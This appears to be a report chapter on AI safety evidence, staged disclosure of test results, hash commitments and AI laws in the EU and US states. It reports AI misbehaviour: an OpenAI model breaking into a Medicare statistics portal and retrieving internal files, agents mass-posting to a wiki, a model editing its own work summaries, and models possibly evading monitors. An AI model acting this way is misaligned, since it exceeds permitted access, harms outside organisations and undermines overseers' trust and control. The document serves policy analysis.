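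- The system and the way people use it stay the same.
- Uses are independent, and future uses resemble past ones. A summer of driving can't justify a winter.
- No mishap has occurred. One mishap disproves the belief that the system has no dangerous fault, so all the confidence built on that belief is lost.

These conditions rule out most uses of the method for a general chatbot. Every large language model gives some bad answers, so nobody can start by believing that it has no faults. The method might apply to a narrow event, such as an agent leaving a sealed environment, if a simple mechanism outside the model prevents it.

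*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on autonomous vehicles, objects to the approach itself. It argues that allowing further testing because earlier testing was free of mishaps exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. It proposes extending operation based on the safety case instead. The calculation quantifies the risk, but the company chooses how much is acceptable, and other people may bear it. If the 92% came from optimism about the design, that optimism would get its first real test on the first users.

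### Evidence from another version or setting

The assumption that a system is unchanged seldom holds for long in AI. When a developer updates a system or uses it somewhere new, it is usually wrong either to discard the old record or to count it in full. The old record is still informative if there is reason to think the new version or setting is no worse. Regulators make a similar judgement when they accept a medical device as equivalent to an older one or approve a plan for later changes.

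The 2020 study of self-driving cars calculated how much difference such a judgement makes. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The table shows how far its successor, version B, must drive without a death to support the same claim.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles for B |
|---|---|
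| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% therefore requires more than a quarter of the original testing. In the bottom row, B needs more testing than A did from scratch because the assessor had 90% confidence in A's design but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. The assessor should add any direct evidence about B's design.

At first, more incident-free miles for version A make both versions look safer. But if A's record becomes extremely good, the least favourable explanation is that A is exceptionally safe and version B is worse, so B needs more testing of its own.

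*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies the case where only the setting changes. In its example, a car has driven in a city through the winter, and the assessor wants to know whether it will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer driving scenarios. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that its failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter. The second belief is reasonable because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

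The paper gives a confidence of 84.4% after 200 clean summer scenarios with no winter evidence, and 89.9% when 1,000 clean winter scenarios are added. It estimates that those 1,000 winter scenarios raise confidence as much as about 120 more summer ones would. Further winter driving adds less and less, and confidence approaches a ceiling, because no amount of winter driving can settle whether summer is worse.

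The published figures appear too high, and the paper omits the proof. A prior that meets all the paper's stated conditions gives about 83% without the winter record and 85% with it, and the least favourable prior can't give more than that. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

Old evidence carries over more easily if the developer recorded the situations it came from. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-relevant machine learning, models failure probabilities separately for each situation. Suppose that 10 of the chatbot's 12 harmful answers came from 10,000 medical conversations, and the other 2 from 40,000 conversations on other subjects. The rates are then 100 and 5 per 100,000. If medical questions make up 5% of general use instead of 20%, the expected overall rate is:

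0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 5 = 9.75 per 100,000

This figure is almost exactly the original forecast of 10, so the limited release results were consistent with the forecast. The combined estimate of 17.8 was too high because the testers asked unusually many medical questions. The calculation assumes that the rate within each subject stays the same, which may not be true if the public asks different medical questions from the testers.

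### Why a language-model update may be worse

The belief that a new version is no worse than the last is easiest to defend if the change is small and a separate safety mechanism stays in place. But an update to a language model can change many behaviours at once. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5, some for the better and some for the worse. So whether GPT-5.4 was no worse than GPT-5.2 depends on the behaviour.

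A developer that wants to carry over its whole safety record after an update needs every important rate of misbehaviour to be no worse than before. If it were 95% sure of this for each of 20 rates, and the changes were independent, the chance that none had become worse would be about 36%. An update can also introduce kinds of misbehaviour that earlier counts did not include, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking.

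In past updates, about half the rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, so the previous version's rate predicts the new one about as well as an estimate based on 3 events. This is true even if the old rate comes from 700,000 conversations and is almost exactly right for the old model, because more data on that model would not reduce the uncertainty about what the update changed.

A good run of updates provides only limited reassurance. Zhao and Salako's team point out that a system can improve over time even though some updates make it less reliable. A model that extrapolates the trend won't reflect a bad update until new failures appear. A developer can do better by replaying the same recent conversations with the old and new versions, as in Deployment Simulation.

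### Results that should not be averaged

All these methods combine evidence about a rate, but some questions are about whether a model can do something at all. Suppose one team fails to get a model to complete a simulated cyberattack in 50 attempts, and another team with better tools succeeds in 2 attempts out of 10. The pooled success rate is about 3%, which describes neither team's results. If the question is whether the model can carry out the attack, the two successes show that it can, however many other attempts fail. The developer should check that the successes were real, since a faulty grader or a memorised solution could have produced them. Pooling is useful when the question is how often attackers with similar tools would succeed.

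For a rare catastrophe, data from after release may have almost no effect on the combined estimate. Suppose a developer forecasts one catastrophe in 10 million uses and gives the forecast a weight of 10 million uses. After 50,000 uses without a catastrophe, the estimate is one in 10.05 million. Almost all of that estimate comes from the original assumption, though it may look like a finding from real use. The developer should report the assumption separately from the upper bound that the 50,000 uses support, which is only about one in 17,000 by the 3/n rule.

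The chance that a safety argument is wrong can also matter more than the calculated risk. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as reminders of how badly assessments before operation can fail. Suppose the calculated chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion per use, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and the true figure is one in 100,000. The average risk is then about one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance of a flaw, so looking for the flaw would reduce it more than refining the calculation would.

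Counting all failures together can also hide which kinds occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In one illustration, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with 2 needless interventions and 2 missed dangers. A log that recorded only "4 failures" would look the same if all four had been missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that even an assessor who tries to use such coarse data cautiously may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

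When measures disagree, evaluators need to investigate why before combining them. Suppose that after an update, automated alerts about a chatbot fall from 20 to 10 per 100,000 conversations, while user complaints rise from 10 to 20. The average of the two rates is 15 both before and after the update, so it would show no change. The model may have become better at avoiding the monitor, or users may be complaining because it now refuses harmless requests. Reading a random sample of the conversations that drew complaints but no alerts would help distinguish these explanations.

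## What should be disclosed at each stage, and to whom?

Staged disclosure gives different audiences different parts of the test results, at times set by a stated schedule. A single document published on release day comes too late for a hospital that must repair its software before attackers get a new tool, and it may have to leave out details of a flaw that nobody has repaired yet.

### What each audience needs

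Staff need information first, because they start using a model before outsiders do. Before engineers give it access to the company's code, they need to learn its known faults, what they must not let it do, and whom to tell if it misbehaves.

Outside evaluators need the model and enough background to interpret their results: which version they have, which safeguards are on, and what earlier tests found. They also need time to finish before the decision. SecureBio had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, which left little time to act on a surprising result.

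Governments mainly need notice of capabilities that could threaten the public, along with the planned release date. So do the people who must prepare defences, such as software maintainers, hospitals and power companies. They need to know what kind of attack to expect, but seldom how to carry it out. If a capability will become available on date R and preparation takes a period p, then:

latest useful notice = R − p

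Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June and hospitals need ten weeks to prepare. They must hear by 23 March.

The public needs the test results, the test conditions and a list of what the developer has left out. Release is the natural time to disclose these, because that is when people begin to rely on the system. But a model can also harm outsiders before release, so the public sometimes needs this information earlier.

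### Reasons to wait and reasons to publish

The strongest reason for withholding a result is that its details would help someone do harm. This reason weakens for a software flaw once the maintainer has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. A method for making a pathogen more dangerous can't be fixed this way and may never be safe to publish. Yet according to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, government and industry have less-developed ways to share information about biological threats than about cyber threats, and no established channel exists for biological ones.

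Developers also keep test questions secret, because a test stops measuring ability once its answers are in a model's training data. This reason no longer applies once a developer retires the test. The developer can then publish the questions and let outsiders judge whether they measured what the developer claimed.

It is harder to tell when commercial reasons for withholding information stop applying. Secrecy about a launch ends with the launch, but a company can claim for years that a training method still gives it an advantage. A fixed expiry date would prevent this, though it would sometimes force the company to disclose a method that was still valuable.

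Early publication lets outsiders find mistakes while the developer can still change its decision, and it gives defenders time to prepare. Both benefits shrink with delay. Early publication also creates a record that the developer can't adjust to fit the outcome, a benefit that is lost once the outcome is known. Publishing more later can't make up for waiting too long. Each withheld item should therefore have a date or an event, such as a repair, after which the developer publishes it or explains publicly why it still can't.

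### System cards and risk reports

The system card is the usual form of disclosure at release, reaching everyone at once and describing something close to the product they will use. OpenAI kept revising Astra's card after release. This is useful as long as each change has a date, because readers can then work out what the card contained on the day of the decision.

NPR found that system cards can give few details about how developers reached their results. Evaluators told NPR that no standard governs what evaluation reports include. Readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test unless they know how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and which safeguards were in place.

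Relying on system cards also ties disclosure to launch dates. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, OpenAI admitted that it had often held findings about misalignment until it had several to report together, or until it released a new model. A fault found in March might stay private until a launch in August. If a company shelves a model before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, there is no system card to put the finding in.

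Regular risk reports like Anthropic's avoid this problem. Anthropic can redact the public version, but under its Responsible Scaling Policy, as rewritten in February 2026, outside reviewers can in some circumstances read the report with few or no redactions and publish their own assessment. Suppose Anthropic redacts the tests behind a claim that a model can't help build a biological weapon. The public can't check the claim, but a reviewer can, without describing the tests, say whether they support it. This works only if the reviewer is free to say that a redaction was unnecessary or hid an important weakness. The check would also be stronger if every redacted report were reviewed this way.

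### Notice of dangerous capabilities

O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed an early warning system for abilities that could serve both attack and defence. It has four steps:

1. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside evaluator, discovers evidence of a dangerous capability.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, which acts as a clearinghouse for such evidence.
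3. The coordinator passes important reports to the government agencies and companies that could respond.
4. They investigate further and prepare countermeasures, ideally before the capability becomes widely available.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, took the idea from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details later. The memo also borrowed the American system of assigning particular agencies to particular sectors, because it was unclear who was responsible for responding to some kinds of AI threat.

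The comparison with software flaws is useful but incomplete, because a flaw usually has one maintainer who can repair it. If a model can attack many kinds of hospital software, its developer can restrict the model, but hundreds of organisations may have to repair their own systems. The coordinator helps mainly by reaching those organisations, which a developer could hardly do alone.

Apollo Research wants developers to report even earlier, as soon as they identify "precursory" capabilities, warning signs that a more dangerous ability may follow. Earlier reporting gives more time to respond but produces more false alarms. If one warning sign in ten led to a dangerous capability, the coordinator would get nine false alarms for every correct warning. That is acceptable if the first response is only to investigate, but not if hospitals have to rebuild their networks after each report.

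Early notice can also favour organisations the developer already knows. Anthropic, for example, chose the first organisations to get Claude Mythos Preview. Aspen Digital argues for public rules on early access for defenders, including who is eligible. A developer can publish such rules without publishing technical details, just as a software company can explain how it handles reports of flaws without revealing the flaws.

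### Publishing forecasts and scoring them

A developer can let others check its expectations by publishing forecasts of a model's misbehaviour before release and scoring them afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest including the forecasts and scores in system cards. They would check whether the developer had missed any important kind of misbehaviour, whether the rate of each known kind had moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were. The first check matters because a developer could otherwise score well by forecasting only familiar faults.

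A useful forecast specifies the rate, the definition of the fault, the period and how many replies will be checked. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is an increase from 50 cases to 70 in 100,000 replies. With random variation, a sample of that size would usually contain between about 36 and 64 cases if the rate had not changed, and between about 54 and 86 if the forecast was right. A count of 75 would therefore support the forecast over no change, but a count of 60 would fit both. With a million replies, the two ranges would no longer overlap.

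The developer should also set the scoring date in advance and keep the old graders until then. If OpenAI had put such a commitment on record, it might have scored its GPT-5.5 forecasts.

Some parts of a forecast may have to stay secret. If a developer publishes its full grading prompt, the prompt could end up in training data and teach later models to evade its criteria. But if the developer keeps the prompt private, outsiders can't tell whether it changed the prompt after seeing the results. The developer can solve this problem with a hash commitment, publishing a hash of the prompt before seeing the results so that anyone later shown the prompt can check that it hasn't changed.

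### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always produces the same string, while changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file.

Anthropic used this method on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, of which maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1%. Publishing the rest would have armed attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding them made some of their claims hard to verify, so they committed to a set of secret documents:

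1. They put a description of each flaw, or a program demonstrating it, in a document.
2. They ran each document through a hash function called SHA-3 and published the resulting 56-character string. The page lists 15 of these.
3. They kept the documents private while Anthropic reported the flaws to the maintainers.
4. They promised to replace each hash with a link to its document once the disclosure process was complete, at most 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting the flaw.
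5. Anyone can then hash the published document. If the result matches the string from April, the document existed then and nobody has changed it since.

To cheat, Anthropic would have needed two different documents with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts, which is more than 100 trillion years at a trillion attempts a second.

The hashing is mathematically sound, but a hash proves nothing about a document's contents until Anthropic publishes the document. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. Publishing a document would show what it contained in April, but not whether it was complete. Anthropic also selected the 15 documents from thousands of claimed flaws, so they can't confirm the total. The date is reliable only if someone other than Anthropic has kept a copy of the page.

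On 17 July, 101 days after the announcement, the page still showed only the hashes. Anthropic had not broken its promise to publish the details within 135 days of reporting the flaws if it had reported them on or after 4 March. But its launch announcement had promised to reveal the specifics after a fix was in place, and the two promises conflict if a repair takes longer than 135 days. Publishing by the deadline would then help attackers, while waiting for the repair could leave the claim unchecked indefinitely.

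A developer could commit to a grading prompt or a secret forecast in the same way, with two precautions. First, it should add a long random string to the document before hashing it. Without it, if the forecast is a rate between 0% and 1%, rounded to two decimal places, an outsider could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Second, the developer should label every commitment, promise to open all of them by a set date, and expect readers to count any it leaves closed as failures. Otherwise, it could hash ten conflicting forecasts and reveal only the one that came true.

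### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, until about three weeks later. In the meantime, Google's Tulsee Doshi told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model's safety.

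Within days of the experimental release, Google opened the model to free users of its Gemini app. Some experimental releases are limited, with documentation still in progress, but here the label was a poor guide to how many people were exposed. If Google had finished the tests that justified this access, it could have published a short, provisional summary of the results. Instead, for three weeks, users had to trust Google's judgment that the results were good enough.

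The delay shows how easily a company can postpone a report if the deadline depends on what the company calls a release. A deadline tied to when outsiders first get access would be harder to postpone. The delay doesn't show that the tests were poor or that the model was dangerous.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's delay in 2026 was more serious because one of its models had already hacked an outside organisation. In June, the experimental model broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to the company's account, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was asked during training and evaluation to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. It was supposed to use published statistics, but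 it got into a non-public part of the service, ran commands and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

The timeline draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, as summarised in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The public announcement in the last row comes from *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

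| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

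OpenAI didn't detect the breach for 54 days, and found it only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review earlier training and evaluation. It then failed to disclose the breach to the agency for another 29 days. When it did, it wrote to an address for security tips from the public, and the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

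OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. This second reason explains the choice of inbox better than it explains the four-week delay.

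Although waiting for facts is sometimes reasonable, since a false alarm wastes other people's time, the wait in this case did not produce an accurate notice. OpenAI wrote in its September email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but in a later statement it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It may have discovered this in between, or meant something different by "credentials". Either way, an early warning marked as incomplete would have let Services Australia search its own logs, which might have held evidence that OpenAI didn't have.

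OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Kwon told the hearing the company had learned to notify people even when it has only partial information. There is some evidence of change, since the company alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours when an OpenAI agent hacked another system in the state. Kwon credited new live monitoring of models in training, so the improvement came from faster detection as well as greater willingness to report.

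### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, between its email to Services Australia and the public announcement, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It had promised such a framework after it was also late to disclose that its agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the posts for weeks. OpenAI explained that it had treated the posts as a research finding about misalignment and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident.

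Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks for disclosure. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need minor investigation within 12. More complex cases, including those that may require notifying someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the third track.

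The framework is therefore strictest for the cases least likely to have hurt anyone. A victim's need to fix a vulnerability is a good reason to delay publication, but only until the fix is done. A limit like Anthropic's 135 days would prevent an indefinite delay. The victim, however, should be told as soon as possible.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework. None covered the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had documented five weeks earlier. The company also warned readers not to use the reports to judge how often misalignment occurs. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* mentions 27 instances in which an unreleased model edited summaries that it used to continue its own work, but readers would need the total number of summaries the model wrote to tell whether such edits were rare or common.

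### A specimen schedule

The schedule below combines these practices and proposals. The time limits are illustrative, and a law or contract may require faster notice.

| Stage | What to disclose, and to whom | What may wait, and until when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | To safety staff and embedded evaluators: results from checkpoints. To a government coordinator: signs of a dangerous capability, within five days of discovery | A public summary, until release or for six months, whichever comes first |
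| 2. Before internal use | To staff: known faults, limits on use and how to report problems. To the public: hashes of forecasts and grading prompts | The documents behind the hashes, until the scoring date |
| 3. Before release | To evaluators: the near-final system and earlier results, for at least 20 business days. To governments and defenders: dangerous capabilities and the planned date, early enough to prepare. To the public, on the day outsiders get access: the system card | Test questions, until the developer retires the test. Dangerous biological detail, with a yearly outside review of whether it must stay secret |
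| 4. Limited release | To testers: known faults. To the public, before access widens: the number of uses, the faults found and the reasons for widening | Details of software flaws, until repair or for 135 days |
| 5. General use | To the public: forecast scores after three months, dated corrections, and incident reports with exposure | Personal data, indefinitely |
| Incident at any stage | To the affected organisation and its government: what the developer knows, within 48 hours | Public details, until repair or for 135 days |

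The six-month limit in the first row covers models that the developer shelves or never meant to release. The 135-day limits, like Anthropic's, may expire before a repair is ready.

### Who decides what to withhold?

Critics can object that the developer would still choose what goes into such a schedule. The developer could meet every deadline and mislead people by classing an embarrassing result as dangerous detail, or by skipping a test whose result it would have to publish. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a case, but technical staff decide whether to make it public.

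A developer can also select evidence to make a danger look worse. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing laboratories that each receive private warnings and decide whether to share them. If one laboratory might be exaggerating a risk to slow its rival, the rival has reason to ignore even a real warning. In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This result is theoretical, but reassuring evidence from a developer has the same credibility problem.

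One answer is a public register of everything the developer has withheld, listing each item's general type, the reason for secrecy and the date on which that reason expires, but not the contents. Outsiders could then see how many items were withheld as "dangerous detail", though they would need a reviewer with full access to judge whether the developer had applied that label honestly. Some evaluators already publish their full reports on their own websites, which stops a developer from quoting only the favourable parts, but they still depend on the developer for access. A coordinator that accepts reports from any finder, as O'Brien and colleagues propose, would at least let evaluators warn the government directly.

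Legal duties would go further. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. OpenAI wants explicit industry-wide standards for disclosing misalignment, and told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. But a duty to report covers only what a developer has noticed. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, and OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing old records.

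## What do laws require at each stage?

Most AI laws require developers to publish or submit documents around the time of release, but few let a regulator stop the release. The European Union has the most detailed duties, with one set for general-purpose models and another for systems used in sensitive fields. In the United States, three states have passed very similar laws on the most powerful models, but there is no federal equivalent. American medical-device law has the most developed rule on changing a system after release.

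### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Article 55 also requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for breaking them began a year later.

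Article 55 gives little detail on methods or deadlines, but the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (2025) supplies them. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with Article 55, while other developers must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

During development, the code requires a company to run lighter tests at trigger points it has defined beforehand, such as reaching a certain amount of computing power or widening access. The company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office a Model Report by that day. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and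 outputs from each relevant test, so it can't show only flattering ones. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith.

After release, the company must monitor the model and update the report if it has reason to believe something has materially undermined the justification. Suppose a company justified a release by showing that its model could not write working cyberattacks. If it then plans to give the model ten times as much computing power per answer, and the model can write them with that increase, the company must complete a new assessment before offering the change to users. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must give the AI Office each updated report within five business days of completing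 it.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. It is 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. If the company knows little by then, it can report what it has and add more later. The public sees much less than the AI Office, because the code requires companies to publish summaries of their reports only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

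### High-risk systems in the European Union

The Act's second set of duties covers systems whose use makes them high-risk, such as programs that screen job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in products such as lifts. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself. The technical file must contain test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

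Article 72 requires the provider to plan its monitoring before release and then to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

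A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, a hiring program can keep learning from new applications without a new assessment if the provider described that learning and its limits in the original one. If the provider starts selling the program as a tool for deciding promotions, it has to be assessed again because its purpose has changed.

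None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Most systems already on sale by those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a provider could avoid the duties for years by making only minor changes to an old system.

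Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider with its own duties if the new training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because a small amount of extra training can make a model stop refusing harmful requests.

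### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are those trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These large developers must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how they set capability thresholds, use outside evaluators and respond to incidents. It must also explain how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The law therefore covers decisions about extensive internal use as well as release, but each company sets the standards a model must meet.

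By the day of release, the developer must publish a transparency report. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. The duty applies whenever a developer makes a model available to a third party for use, whatever the developer calls the release. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google probably could not have delayed publication by three weeks by calling the release experimental. The law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, but it could be unclear whether this exemption covers early partners who both test a model and use it for their own work.

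Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are confidential. The provision requires the company to report the assessments it has made, but doesn't specify how often it must make them or what they must test.

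A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

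OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal was probably not a critical safety incident under this definition, because nobody is known to have been hurt. If it had been, the law would have required OpenAI to report it to California within 15 days, but not to tell the Australian agency whose system the model had entered. OpenAI told that agency 29 days after documenting the breach. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered work on changes to state law. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the proposals included widening the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

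Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) examine how California should put SB 53 into practice in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study. They find that important choices remain open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. They conclude that California needs stronger evaluators, enough information about serious incidents, and a way to respond to AI that could automate AI research. They also defend the law's basic approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. They argue that acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks, so producing evidence is a sensible first step. The study advises on the law's design and does not measure how well companies have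 complied.

California has since moved towards more outside checking. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September. One requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029, and the other creates an optional state credential for organisations that verify AI systems. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November Newsom released recommendations that would go much further but do not yet bind developers. Under these recommendations, the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

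### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats most of SB 53, including the thresholds and the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The main difference is that a developer must report incidents faster, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. It therefore can't wait for its investigation to finish before reporting.

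The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act replaces this prohibition with a duty to publish information by the day of release.

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened a registration portal on 10 November. Large developers must register by 1 January and will deal with DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A state research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, developers must submit summaries of risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so the summary for January to March 2027 is due by 30 April. A developer needs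 DIGIT's agreement to follow a different schedule, whereas in California it can choose its own.

Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties start a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers must publish a framework from 1 January 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The clause on transparency reports has no separate start date, so it presumably applies from 2027. For the first year, large developers would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. They will probably use the frameworks they wrote for California. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours.

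Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it has complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and has adequate internal controls, so a developer with a weak framework could pass while releasing a dangerous model.

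### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

None of the three state laws requires developers to give a government agency their models before release. Federal testing is also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, tests models under agreements with companies. Its predecessor signed the first of these agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

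In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Little seems to have changed by 18 November, when Random Lengths News wrote that the federal government was leaving AI companies to police themselves.

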